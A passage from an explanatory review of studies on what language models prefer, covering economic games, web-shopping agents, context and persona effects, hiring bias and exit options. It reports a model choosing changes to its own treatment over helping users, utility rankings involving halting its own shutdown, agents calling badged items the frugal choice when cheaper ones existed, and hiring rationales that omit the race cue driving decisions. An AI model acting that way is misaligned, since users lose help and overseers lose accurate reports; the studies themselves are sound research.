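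For a more even comparison, Abels and colleagues checked whether each persona's fitted weights from one game were closer to those from another game or to those from the menus. For money and the environment, the weights from another game were generally closer. For inequality, the menu weights were almost as close. For altruism, both were close for Gemma and Qwen, while Muse's weights in the public goods game were closer to its menu weights than to its weights in other games. The menus therefore helped predict play, at least when a persona gave the model clear priorities. They were least reliable for predicting how a model would trade money against the environment.

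The games also use the same tokens, the same eleven moves and a partner who follows a rule. Some of the transfer between them may come from this shared format rather than from a preference that would hold in a different kind of task.

Fitting preferences and decision habits together predicted moves left out of the fitting better than fitting preferences alone and assuming nearly perfect play. It also did better than fitting habits alone with preferences fixed at their intended values. So neither random errors nor unusual preferences alone explain the departures from the instructions.

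### Equal splits and job offers

*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like a much stronger preference for equality. The study tested open-weight models, mostly with 7 to 27 billion parameters, in allocation games where a model divides a fixed sum between itself and another party. In the dictator version, the other party cannot refuse, so a selfish player would keep everything. Most of the models offered close to an even split.

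Cook and colleagues fitted a standard formula named after the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in which people dislike having more than others and also dislike having less. For a player with x who is ahead of someone with y, the utility is

U = x − k(x − y)

Giving away one dollar costs the player a dollar and narrows the gap by two, so a player who puts weight k on the gap prefers to give when k is more than one half. An even split therefore implies a strong dislike of inequality, and the estimates of k for the models were higher than those typical of human experiments.

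This seems to conflict with the near-zero inequality weights that Abels and colleagues found in their menus. But the formula can also be written as

U = (1 − k)x + ky

While the player is ahead, disliking the gap is mathematically the same as caring about the other's payoff. If k is one half, the player values both payoffs equally, which is what Abels and colleagues found in their menus. Choices in which the player is behind can separate the two motives, because only a player who dislikes gaps would then want the other to have less. The studies also used different models and tasks, so the agreement may be partly coincidental.

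Even in a one-step game, how a model divides money can reflect something other than a preference. Cook and colleagues found that the models' written reasoning often referred to known results from economics. A model that recognises the dictator game may reproduce a familiar answer from its training data. A model may also split the money evenly because training rewarded responses that sound fair. Cook and colleagues did not try to separate these explanations.

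The models kept more for themselves when the division was disguised as a currency exchange. Describing the decision in the third person instead of the first also changed the splits. If the currency-exchange description hid the fact that someone else would receive the money, the models could have kept more without caring less about equality.

Researchers can also steer a model without changing its prompt by using a control vector, a direction in the model's internal activity that they associate with a concept such as selfishness. Adding the vector while the model generates an answer can push the output towards or away from that concept. In the allocation games, control vectors reliably moved the models towards higher payoffs for themselves, although the effects depended on the task. Personas were weaker and less reliable, particularly with newer models. The personas in this study described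 demographic or social characteristics, whereas those in Abels and colleagues' study directly specified what the model should value, which probably explains much of the difference in their effects.

Cook and colleagues then used a sequence of decisions based on economist John McCall's classic model of job search. A worker receives wage offers one at a time and must accept or reject each. Rejecting a low offer means giving up income now for the chance of a better job, so the offers the worker accepts show how patient the worker is.

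To see how such an inference works, suppose that every offer is either 50 or 100 per month with equal probability, that a job lasts forever and that the worker earns nothing while searching. If δ is the value now of a dollar received next month, accepting 50 is worth

50 / (1 − δ)

Holding out for 100 is worth

50δ / [(1 − δ)(1 − δ/2)]

The second figure is larger when δ is more than 2/3, so a worker who rejects 50 must be at least that patient. But this conclusion depends on what the worker believes about future offers. If it thinks that only one offer in four will be 100, the same rejection implies a δ of more than 0.8. An observer who doesn't know the worker's beliefs could easily mistake optimism for patience.

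The models' acceptances and rejections were less consistent with a single level of patience than their allocations had been with a concern for equality. The models were also harder to steer. Cook and colleagues suggest that randomness and details of the context have more influence in this kind of task. The models may have weaker preferences about time than about fairness, or they may have trouble working out the value of waiting, and their accept-or-reject decisions alone aren't enough to tell which.

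### When a discount badge gets in the way

Web agents face messier choices than either of these, and the page itself can influence what they do. Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, built copies of shopping, travel, restaurant and property sites and gave four agents 14 tasks, such as buying headphones or booking a flight. The prompt described a user called Sarah who held a value such as frugality or tradition, or had a concrete preference such as vegan food. The experiment therefore tested whether agents act on a user's values and preferences, not whether they act on their own measured preferences.

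The instructions influenced the 427 runs that reached the final page. For example, an agent shopping for a user who valued tradition looked for family-owned cafés, and values such as universalism led agents to organic products. But discounts and bestseller badges often overrode the instructions. When the user valued frugality, the agents consistently chose the first headphones with a discount badge and described them as the frugal option, even when comparable headphones without a badge cost less. In some runs, an agent wrote about the environment and then bought an item because of its discount.

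Searches were also much shorter on tasks with badges. When the prompt included a value, GPT-4o averaged 5.86 steps on tasks without badges and 2.60 on tasks with them. The drop was similar for DeepSeek V3.1 and Claude Opus 4, but smaller and not statistically significant for OpenAI's Operator. Only six of the 14 tasks had badges, so these averages compare different tasks, and some of the shopping tasks needed fewer steps regardless of badges. The difference remained when Gebreegziabher and colleagues controlled for task type, though its exact size is uncertain.

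Runs whose outcome matched the user's values took 1.77 more steps on average than runs whose outcome contradicted them. A longer search may help an agent find a suitable option, but an agent that takes the instruction more seriously might also search longer. Gebreegziabher and colleagues suggest that training could reward agents for finishing quickly, and that a badge would then give them an easily justified reason to stop.

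The frugal agents' mistake has at least two other possible explanations. An agent might aim for the lowest price but mistake the badge for a sign of it, or it might correctly identify the cheapest pair and still choose the one with the badge. Asking the agent to name the cheapest headphones just before it buys a pair would help to distinguish the two.

When the prompt specified no values, the agents tended to buy cheap and popular products. All the milk and headphones they bought in this condition were among the cheapest 40% available. The models may prefer such products by default, or they may be guessing what most users want. The agents in this study were older models, and newer ones may compare products more thoroughly.

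### Knowing that the way is blocked

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure what an agent knows separately from what it does. They put gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in a small maze drawn with text characters. The model had to pick up a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At every step, it saw the whole map and chose to move left, right, up or down.

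In three of the failures Okcu and colleagues examined closely, the model tried to walk into a wall. When they then asked it about the same map, it correctly reported each time that the direction it had chosen was blocked. We have no reason to think the model preferred to hit the wall. More plausibly, it failed to use information it could report, although the separate question may have led it to detect a wall it had missed when it moved.

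For a broader measure, Okcu and colleagues trained probes, small programs that estimate the model's position and other facts about the maze from its internal activity. They also inferred from its moves how much it valued each position. The belief-action gap is the difference between the expected value of the best available move and that of the move the model made, given the position that the probes attribute to it:

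gap = max over b of E[value after b] − E[value after the chosen move]

Suppose the probes indicate an 80% chance that moving up leads to a position worth 4 and a 20% chance that it leads to one worth 1. The expected value of moving up is then 3.4. If the model moves right, to a position worth 2 in either case, the gap between the best move's expected value and that of the chosen move is 1.4. The gap is zero when the model makes the best move given what it appears to believe, even if that belief is wrong.

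Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap between the model's moves and its apparent values was 0.467 when the researchers made it answer immediately and 0.268 when it reasoned first. Better information about its position doesn't seem to explain the improvement, because its position was harder to read from its activity after reasoning. In tests on states left out of the training, the probes identified the exact position 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% afterwards.

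Okcu and colleagues also tracked which move the model favoured at successive points in its reasoning. In the subset where they questioned it as it reasoned, the favoured move changed 682 times, and only 14 of those changes coincided with any of its six reports about the maze becoming correct or incorrect. The favoured move went from optimal to worse 161 times, and all six reports stayed correct in 66 of those cases. The model could therefore often describe the maze correctly while coming to favour a worse move.

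These measurements depend on rough estimates. The inferred values predicted only 29.2% of moves in new positions before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves. Some of the gap may come from errors in the estimated values rather than from the model. Okcu and colleagues state that their methods do not identify the cause of each failure, and they tested only one model in one maze.

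Success is easier to judge in a maze than in an essay competition or on a shopping site, because everyone agrees on what counts as success and the researchers can calculate the best move. An agent that often fails to take a step that clearly serves its goal could also fail to help a charity it prefers. Such failures are a weaker explanation for the final rounds of Abels and colleagues' games, where the prompt stated the rules and the partner's behaviour and only one decision remained. Random mistakes would sometimes have left the models with less than predicted from the menus and sometimes with more, but on average the models ended up with more in every game.

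## How the surrounding task and the apparent user change preferences

Someone who asks a model which of two countries has the more interesting culture might be curious or might be writing a school essay. Mentioning the essay can change which country the model picks, even though it doesn't specify what the model should value, unlike an instruction to care only about money or the environment.

### The same pairs in five settings

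Trhlik and colleagues gave five models (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) the same pairs of options in five settings. In the neutral setting, the prompt contained only the question and the two options. In the other four, the model was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog (video blog) script, and had to choose an option to complete it. These prompts named the task in a line above the question and included an instruction below the options to reason within that task. The model could write up to 768 tokens before choosing A or B.

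One experiment covered 15 countries, seven from the Global North and eight from the Global South. Four of its six questions were matters of taste, such as which country has cooler people. The other two asked about democracy and life expectancy, which published data can largely settle. Each model compared all 105 pairs of countries in both orders, 20 times in every setting, for a total of 126,000 choices per model. A further experiment on utilities brought the total for the five models to over 1.2 million.

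For each model and question, Trhlik and colleagues tested whether two settings led to different choices between the same countries. Pairing the five settings in every possible way gave 300 comparisons across all models and questions, and 111 of them (37%) showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about 15 at the 5% threshold they used. Claude's choices changed most often, in 33 of its 60 comparisons, and Llama 8B's least often, in 15.

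As controls, they also varied the wording of the question and the temperature, a setting for how random the model's word choices are. They did this only with Llama 70B.

| What changed for Llama 3.3 70B | Comparisons | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|
| Surrounding task | 60 | 37% |
| Wording of the question | 30 | 10% |
| Temperature | 150 | 5% |

The 10% for wording represents only three results, so it is imprecise, and the 5% for temperature is what chance would produce. The surrounding task clearly mattered more for this model than wording or temperature. The controls don't show whether Claude, which reacted more than this model to the surrounding task, also reacts more to wording.

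A statistically significant difference can be small. The gap between the average ranks of northern and southern countries changed by an average of 1.9 places across settings on matters of taste, but by only 0.4 places on the two factual questions. An earlier audit found that GPT-4o-mini favoured the Global North, but Mistral, Qwen and Claude all leaned towards the South on matters of taste.

A model that changes its answer about life expectancy has not changed a preference, yet 31% of the factual comparisons were significant, not far below the 40% for matters of taste. Claude's answers about democracy differed between eight of the ten pairs of settings. The setting must therefore affect something besides preferences, perhaps how carefully the model recalls figures or what it counts as democratic. The small movement in factual ranks suggests that this effect is weak, but because of it, the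 37% overstates how often preferences changed.

### Stable order, unstable exchange rates

Trhlik and colleagues then repeated part of the utility study by Mazeika and colleagues, using 50 outcomes. The outcomes included lives saved in seven world regions, sums of money, animals saved, new powers for AI systems, world events such as nuclear war, and events affecting the model itself, such as a halt to its shutdown. They fitted a separate set of utilities for each model in each setting.

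The broad order barely changed. Between any two settings, a model's rankings had an average correlation of 0.96. But with 50 outcomes, even a correlation this high leaves room for a lot of movement. If every outcome moved four places, the correlation would still be

ρ = 1 − 6 × (50 × 4²) / (50 × (50² − 1)) ≈ 0.96

Outcomes moved an average of 2.5 places in rank. Across the five models, 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of settings. This figure is high because each outcome was compared across ten pairs and needed only one significant change to be counted. Of the individual comparisons, 21.9% were significant.

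Most of the movement was within groups of similar outcomes. Qwen's rankings of outcomes about human lives had a correlation of only 0.42 between the two settings that differed most, while the correlation for world events never fell below 0.89 for any model. When Claude was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a single death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions when writing the vlog script and for none in the other three settings.

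Mazeika and colleagues based their exchange rates on quantities, but Trhlik and colleagues calculated theirs by dividing one outcome's utility by another's. This division needs a zero point, so they assigned a utility of zero to the outcome "no change".

Suppose outcome A has a utility of 2 and outcome B a utility of 1 when the question stands alone, so A is worth twice as much as B. If the utilities are 1.2 and 1.5 when the model is writing a news article, A is worth only 0.8 times as much as B, and the model now prefers B. With a standard deviation of 1 for each outcome, the model would choose A over B 76% of the time in the neutral setting and 42% of the time when writing the article.

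In this example, the larger rate is 2.5 times the smaller one. For each pair of outcomes, Trhlik and colleagues divided the largest rate across the five settings by the smallest. The median ratio was 2.47, ranging from 1.69 for Llama 8B to 3.68 for Claude. For human lives against large sums of money, the rate typically shifted by a factor of about 1.9.

A rate can shift this much without the order reversing. If the utilities of A and B changed from 2 and 1 to 3 and 0.6, the rate would rise from 2 to 5, a factor of 2.5, but the model would still prefer A. The rate also depends on the zero point. If only "no change" became less attractive, by one unit, the utilities would instead become 3 and 2. The rate would fall from 2 to 1.5, although the model would choose between A and B exactly as before. When one utility is close to zero, a small change in it can shift the rate greatly, which probably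 explains why one pair in twenty shifted by a factor of about 38 or more.

Some of the median shift must also come from sampling error, because the largest of five noisy estimates would exceed the smallest even if the true rate never changed. The controls for wording and temperature covered only the country rankings, so there is no baseline for how far exchange rates move when the setting stays the same. The changes in rank are therefore better evidence of an effect than the figure of 2.47. Even so, a rate measured in one setting is a poor guide to the rate in another.

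### Why a bare question is not a neutral baseline

The neutral prompt moved all five models towards the Global North, and its utilities were also atypical. Only the Reddit setting's utilities differed more from those in the other settings.

With the neutral prompt, the models' written reasoning was formal, much like their reasoning for a school essay, and it hedged more than in any other setting. The models settled on an answer only in the final third of their reasoning, compared with around the midpoint for a news article. A language model has to continue whatever text it receives, and a bare question with two lettered options resembles an exam or a survey more than a request from someone with a job to do, which may be why the model answers like an exam candidate.

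An average over the five settings would depend on which settings the researchers included, so it would not be a context-free preference. A company that uses a model to write travel scripts would learn more from the vlog results than from the neutral ones or the average.

The general pattern was the same when the models answered with a single letter, so the effect also does not depend on letting them reason. It may be smaller in ordinary writing. In an exploratory test, nine models wrote 2,500 texts each, and a program scored the texts for emotion and personality. The models' ranking on a given trait changed between settings, but the typical difference in scores was only 0.3 percentage points. These scores measure tone, so we can't tell from them whether the scripts would recommend different countries from the essays.

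### Who asks

Who the user appears to be can matter as much as the task. Developers often test how a new model responds to people in different roles before they train or release it. Anthropic tested the preferences of Claude Mythos Preview this way and published the results in April 2026 in the model's system card, a report on its tests.

In one test, the model chose between two tasks at a time from a set of 3,600 and had to complete the one it picked. Anthropic then reworded the prompt in four ways. One version dropped the requirement to do the task, another mentioned other agents that would complete the tasks left over, and two asked which task seemed most enjoyable or most engaging. The resulting rankings correlated with one another at 0.73 to 0.89, so whether the model had to do the work made little difference to the broad order of its preferences.

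When the prompt asked which task seemed most helpful, the resulting ranking had a correlation of only 0.48 with the model's usual ranking. The two should have agreed more closely if the model normally chose the task that seemed most helpful. Its usual choices may still have reflected a guess about what the user wanted, since someone who asks about preferences might hope for an interesting answer rather than a helpful one.

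In a second test, the answers depended much more on who was asking. Claude Mythos Preview had earlier suggested changes to its own treatment, such as having some input into its training. Anthropic asked whether it would prefer one of these changes or giving a user minor help, such as saving them a few hours. With a plain question, it chose the change 59% of the time. When the prompt first identified the question as coming from Anthropic's model welfare team, the rate rose to 83% or 91%. The system card gives both figures, but the lower one fits better with the results for other models, whose rates rose again when a note warned that training might lead them to undervalue their own welfare. Claude Opus 4.6's rate rose from 47% to 80% when the welfare team was named and to 90% with the added note, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose only from 40% to 45% and then to 57%.

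Claude Mythos Preview answered consistently within a single framing. Anthropic asked each question 30 times, varying the wording and order, and only 8% of the answers disagreed with the majority. As in the country experiment, a test that only reworded the question would have missed most of the variation. Even under the welfare-team framing, the model put its own treatment above avoiding a minor harm, such as an insult to a user, only 12% of the time.

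Mentioning a welfare team can affect the answer because it suggests both that the people asking hope to hear about the model's welfare and that they could act on the answer. Researchers could separate these effects by attributing the question in one condition to a team that can change the model's treatment but has no stated interest in its welfare, and in another to welfare researchers who cannot change it. The note about training is harder to interpret because it almost specifies which answer the model should give.

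Such trade-offs can also change between model versions. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 was somewhat more willing than earlier models to put greater helpfulness ahead of its own circumstances.

### Who benefits

In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) varied who would benefit from 30 creative and 30 tedious tasks. They told the model that a user needed the result, that a third party would use it, that the task was for the model's own interest, or that no one would read it. In a fifth version, the model could choose freely what to do. As in the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the model had to complete the task it picked. Kumar and colleagues measured the choice by the probabilities the model gave to the two letters, so the score does not depend on the finished work.

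They fitted a Bradley-Terry model with extra terms for position and tedium. Every comparison involved two different tasks, and each task appeared with several beneficiaries, so a preference for a task could not be mistaken for a preference for its beneficiary. For Qwen3-32B, tasks for the user scored 1.57 higher than tasks for a third party, so it would pick the user's task about 83% of the time if the two were otherwise equal.

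Kumar and colleagues then trained copies of this model on synthetic articles, reports and forum threads about how people use AI. All the collections covered the same 1,625 scenarios but gave the users different motives. Most users wanted to exploit others in the antisocial version and to help others in the prosocial version. The table shows how much of the preference for helping the user remained after the antisocial training, with probabilities calculated from the scores in the same way.

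| Task for the user, compared with one for | Original model: gap in score | Original model: chance of choosing the user's task | After antisocial training: gap in score | After antisocial training: chance of choosing the user's task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A third party | 1.57 | 83% | 0.15 | 54% |
| The model itself | 2.82 | 94% | 0.90 | 71% |
| No one | 2.94 | 95% | 1.40 | 80% |

A preference for helping the user can evidently depend on what a model has learned about users in general. But the training changed more than beliefs. All four versions lowered the score of every kind of task relative to opting out, and the antisocial version also raised the model's scores for traits such as Machiavellianism. The model may have come to care less about users because it distrusted them, or it may have adopted some of the outlook described in the documents. To reduce the second possibility, Kumar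 and colleagues trained another copy on documents that did not describe how AI assistants behave. That copy learned much the same beliefs and showed similarly low trust in people, but it made some different decisions in trust games. The preferences about beneficiaries were less clear in a second model, OLMo 3.1 32B.

### Hiring decisions with realistic details

When a model helps decide who gets a job interview, context can change how much it favours candidates of one race or gender. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) compared interview decisions about résumés that differed only in signals of race or gender. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination. With simple prompts like those in earlier studies, interview rates hardly differed between groups. The gap grew to as much as 12 percentage points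 when the prompts also included a company's name, location and culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The gap was always in favour of Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

For Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap rose from 2 to 11 points when the prompt included details from Meta's careers page. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they were given the same details and answered only "yes" or "no". The gap disappeared when models had to reason first, but returned when the prompt also told them to be highly selective. Their written reasons never mentioned race or gender, even for the 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet reversed its decision when only the candidate's apparent race or gender changed.

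The realistic details may have made the models stricter without changing their leaning. Suppose a model scores candidates on a bell curve, gives one group a bonus of 0.2 standard deviations, and accepts everyone above a fixed bar. If it accepts 50% of the other group, it accepts 58% of the favoured group, a gap of 8 points. If it accepts 97.7% of the other group, it accepts 98.6% of the favoured group, so the same bonus produces a gap of less than one point. The instruction to be selective can move the bar, since Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly all candidates when given it. Asking for scores as well as decisions would show whether the bonus had changed.

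Karvonen and Marks also changed the models' internal activity. Using a separate set of synthetic examples, they found a direction u in the activity that differed between descriptions of Black and White candidates, and another for gender. They then replaced each vector of activity v with

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

where v·u is the position of the activity along that direction and b is the midpoint between the two groups. In effect, the model processes every candidate as if they were halfway between the groups. In the four open-weight models that Karvonen and Marks edited, this usually reduced the gap to under 1 point and always to below 2.5. The édit even worked when the only sign of race was membership of a college's alumni network.

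The gap therefore depended on the models' internal representation of race and gender. This does not explain why adding company details produced the gap, because a model would need information about race whether it favoured Black candidates itself or believed the employer wanted to hire more of them. Karvonen and Marks tested a simple version of the second explanation by removing phrases about diversity from Meta's description, and the gap stayed about the same. But a model might still know Meta's reputation from its training data. Attaching the same description to an invented company would remove that source of information.

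Later hiring studies suggest that these gaps vary widely. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested each of 14 models on 24,024 pairs of candidates, using the names and locations of real employers but no description of their culture. None of the 13 models from 2024 or later significantly favoured White-sounding names. The largest gap in favour of Black-sounding names was 3.01 points, and GPT-5.4 mini showed no significant gap. The study kept the prompt fixed, so it cannot show whether added context changes the gap, but its results suggest that naming an employer is not always enough to produce a large one.

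Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, varied the context and found a bias in the opposite direction. They gave six small models pairs of job advertisements with the same title. One version promised equal opportunity, while the other asked for qualities such as "seamless cultural fit". The second version lowered the scores of candidates who were not White. But the models were rating how well each job suited the candidate, so a low score could be a prediction that the employer would treat the candidate badly. Advertisements with words such as "competitive" lowered the scores of women, although in the main comparison the job titles changed along with the wording.

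Changing the question can also reverse a model's apparent preference. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were up to three times more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, yet recommended lower pay for the woman. A single ranking of men and women could not produce both results. In a review of earlier audits, *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) likewise suggests that the direction of the bias may depend on how researchers frame the task.

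### Activation, a changed ranking or a changed guess

A model may choose differently in a new context because the context activated an existing preference, changed the model's ranking, or changed its guess about what the user wants. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't separate a changed preference from a changed guess, and argue that their conclusion holds either way. That is true if the goal is only to predict what the model will choose. The difference matters to anyone who wants to change that choice, because telling the model what the user wants may be enough to correct a wrong guess.

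A small formula shows why the explanations are hard to tell apart. Let P be the probability of choosing A over B, and let

ln[P / (1 − P)] = s × d + g

Here d is the difference between the model's own utilities for A and B, s is how strongly d influences the choice, and g is the influence of the model's guess about what the user wants. Activation raises s, a changed ranking reverses the sign of d, and a changed guess alters g.

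Suppose a model picks A 60% of the time when asked a bare question and 80% of the time in a vlog script. The left side of the formula rises from 0.41 to 1.39. If g is zero at first, either s becoming 3.4 times as large or g rising to 0.98 would explain the increase equally well.

Results for many pairs can rule out activation as the only explanation. If only s changes and g is zero, all the values on the left are multiplied by the same positive number, so no choice can move from one side of 50% to the other. Activation alone therefore can't explain the outcomes that changed places in Trhlik and colleagues' experiments. The hiring results fit activation better, since a small or hidden leaning grew in the same direction at Meta, General Motors and Palantir.

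Even with more pairs, researchers can't tell from choices alone whether a model's ranking has changed or its guess about what people want has changed, because the formula adds the two influences together. For example, all five models moved towards the Global South in vlog scripts. They may have learned similar associations from video scripts in their training data, or they may all have guessed that viewers enjoy hearing about less familiar places.

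Kumar and colleagues came closer to measuring a model's guess about the user's intent separately from its willingness to help. They gave models requests with a harmless, ambiguous or malicious purpose, each preceded by five earlier requests from the same fictional user. These earlier requests involved the same tasks, such as a lesson outline, but had either a helpful or an exploitative purpose. Separate sets of questions asked the model to judge the user's intent and to say how much help it would give. For ambiguous requests, an exploitative history raised the probability of seeing bad intent by 0.09 in the original model and by 0.29 in the prosocial copy, compared with a helpful history.

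With no history, the antisocial copy attributed bad intent to 99% of ambiguous requests and 78% of harmless ones. The rate for ambiguous requests had room to fall, but a helpful history made no difference to it compared with an exploitative one. This copy was also more willing than the original model to help with malicious requests, scoring 0.27 against 0.03 on a scale from refusal to full help. Suspecting users would normally be a reason to help less, so a changed guess about the user can't by itself explain the copy's behaviour.

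The same approach could work for ordinary context effects. Researchers could ask a model, in a separate query, which country the author of a vlog script would want it to choose, then test whether these predictions explain why its choices in the script differ from its answers to the bare question. The model would only have to predict what someone else wants, so the test wouldn't rely on its account of its own choices, which can be inaccurate.

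A more direct method is to keep the surrounding task and state the user's wishes. The prompt for the vlog script could say that the author has no favourite and will use either country, and the bare question could include the same statement. If the model's choices then no longer differ between the two prompts, the original difference probably came from a changed guess about what the user wanted. If they still differ, the task has probably affected the model's own ranking. A second test could have the author ask for a country that the model ranks low, to see how far a known wish can outweigh the model's preference.

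Researchers could also look for effects on a choice that the user has no stake in. Halfway through the script, they could have the model choose which of two charities will receive a small donation from them, and tell it clearly that the script's author will never learn the result. This choice should be affected if the model's ranking has changed and covers charities in the countries concerned, but not if the model was only guessing what makes a good video.

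## Instructions, personas and options to leave

Designers can tell a model what to value, give it a character to play or offer it an option to leave the conversation. With an open-weight model, they can also alter its internal activity while it chooses.

If one of these changes shifts a model's choices, the cause could be activation, suppression or a changed ranking, but the model could also be obeying without any change in its preferences. Obedience and a changed preference look the same in the choices that an instruction names, so the choices it leaves open are a better test.

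### Characters with a background but no stated values

In *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and Cho (2024) tested whether a model's values change when it plays different people. They built random characters from attributes such as age, income, religion and country. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, answered two standard questionnaires about morals and values as 200 of these characters. Each item had six possible answers, and on average a model gave the same answer to an item about 60% of the time.

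To compare subjects, Lee and colleagues calculated an inertia index

I = 1 − H / log₂6

where H = −Σ p log₂p is the entropy of the answers, a measure of how widely they spread over the six options. If the answers are spread evenly, I is 0. If half the characters choose "mostly like me" and half "very much like me", H is 1 and I is about 0.61. The average index was 0.50 for fairness and 0.46 for avoiding harm, but only 0.20 for loyalty to one's group, 0.19 for authority and 0.17 for purity.

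A character's religion mattered much more than its sex, which made almost no difference to any value. In the three models where the researchers could check, the average score for tradition was 2.48 for characters with no religion and 4.32 for Orthodox Christians. Lee and colleagues suggest that training fixes some values and leaves others open to change, and they acknowledge that the effect of religion may reflect a stereotype.

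The steady answers about harm don't necessarily show "inertia". One item is the statement that hurting a defenceless animal is among the worst things a person can do. Most people would probably agree with it whatever their income or religion, so a model that played every character perfectly would also give steady answers. Finding out whether the models varied too little would require comparing their answers with those of real people who fit the descriptions.

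Lee and colleagues also drew three separate sets of 200 personas and found that each model's results correlated at about 0.99 or higher across the sets. They conclude that the bias lies in the models. But averages over 200 random personas would barely differ between sets even if each persona strongly affected the answers given under it. They also found that the order of values was almost the same with and without personas, but this could also result from averaging, because personas with opposite effects can cancel out.

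An earlier study, *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* (2023), found that even unrelated text could change the values ChatGPT expressed. The importance it gave to achievement changed when questions about the programming language C++ replaced questions about Python, and the importance it gave to stimulation changed when the text was about gospel instead of jazz. Both results can be true, because an average over many characters can stay the same while individual contexts shift the answers in different directions.

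### Characters who say what they like

A persona prompt can also state preferences directly. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had models choose which of two tasks to complete, drawing the pairs from a pool of 6,000 tasks that included real user requests, mathematics problems and harmful requests. They then had Gemma 3 27B play six characters, including a mathematician who has no patience for creative writing, a slacker who wants whatever takes the least effort, and a villain who enjoys making people suffer.

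These characters changed the ranking a great deal. The correlation between a character's utilities and the default assistant's was never much above 0.45, and for the villain it was −0.15. By comparison, adding the sentence "You are a helpful assistant" to the prompt gave utilities that correlated at 0.975 with the default ones.

This mostly reflects the model following the persona descriptions it was given. The mathematician persona ranked writing a scene for a romantic comedy near the bottom, largely in line with its description. According to the villain persona's description, helping someone learn makes its skin crawl, and its least preferred tasks included naming three types of renewable energy.

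The two studies conflict less than they appear to. The characters in Lee and colleagues' study had a background but no stated values, so the prompt did not discourage the model from avoiding harm. The villain's prompt did, and the model's choices changed. In the economic games, too, personas that specified what to value had stronger effects than personas that described a type of person.

### Bold, cautious or exact

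Instructions about risk show how precisely a prompt can set a model's preferences. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, gave six small open models a 13-item questionnaire that financial planners use. One item offers a choice between $1,000 in cash and a gamble, such as a 5% chance of $100,000. A higher total score means a greater appetite for risk.

With neutral wording, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 25.6, which counts as average. It scored 42.2 when the prompt encouraged risk and 14.7 when the prompt urged caution. The version of Llama without instruction training moved much less, from 27.8 up to 31.2 and down to 21.4. Because the instruction-trained model started near the middle and moved far in both directions, it was probably following the prompts. If the prompts were activating an existing leaning, they would not work equally well in both directions.

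A model can also have an average score without having any settled preference. Wang, Li and Chen fitted many kinds of utility function to each model's choices between lotteries. The best one predicted 93.9% of the choices of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but only 60.1% of those of a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (a smaller model trained on its outputs), although both had average scores on the questionnaire.

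The researchers then tried to give models an exact attitude to risk. One of their targets was a standard family of utility functions,

u(x) = x^(1−θ) / (1 − θ)

where a larger θ means more caution, and u(x) is ln(x) when θ is 1. Take an even chance of $100 or $200, which pays $150 on average. A player with θ = 1 would swap this gamble for a certain $141, and one with θ = 0.71 for a certain $144. A risk-seeking player with θ = −5 would want $179. The word "cautious" doesn't distinguish between the first two.

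Wang, Li and Chen put up to 40 sample choices by the target player into the prompt, but the models became no better at predicting its other choices. Fine-tuning worked much better. After the models' weights were adjusted with a method that trains a model to favour one answer over another, they matched the target player on 85% to 98% of new choices, depending on the model and the target, and on 71% to 94% when each question had four lotteries instead of two.

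The models chose differently without being told to, so fine-tuning changed the ranking itself. It is less clear how far the change extends, because on a second questionnaire the models that had learned different attitudes to risk differed most on financial risks and less on ethical, social, recreational and health risks. The six models are also small and fairly old, and a stronger model might infer the target from 40 examples.

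Telling models to adopt a preference has worked better than telling them to set one aside. Models told to be neutral or not to discriminate still favoured themselves or certain groups of job candidates. Reminding models of their stated values often moved them further from those values, while demanding great effort clearly improved their writing. Perhaps this is because a model can follow "take the risky option" just by reading the options, but to follow "be neutral" it would first have to detect its own leaning.

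### Three ways to leave a conversation

An exit option gives the model something to do besides answering or refusing. Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025), in *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, compared three kinds:

- The leaving tool comes with a description that the model can read from the start. It may call the tool if it "would prefer to switch to a new interaction" and have its context cleared.
- The leaving phrase comes with nearly the same explanation in the system prompt, but the model leaves by writing the word SWITCHCONVERSATION.
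- The leaving question arrives after the model has replied, as a message that announces a well-being check. The model answers with one symbol to continue, or with another if it has felt "disrespected, upset, uncomfortable" or would simply prefer a new conversation. The researchers then delete the question and the answer.

In all three, the model was told that its response would not affect the conversation. A choice to leave was therefore a stated preference, even when the model made it by calling a tool. Not every model took into account that leaving would have no effect. Qwen2.5-7B sometimes called the tool 5 to 15 times and, when nothing happened, did what the user had asked.

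Ensign and colleagues first used real conversations from WildChat and ShareGPT, two public collections made up largely of people talking to older OpenAI models. Three open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 2 2B and GLM-4 32B) wrote a new reply to every user message, given the original conversation up to that point. They chose to leave at some point in 0.28% to 32% of the conversations, depending on the model and the method.

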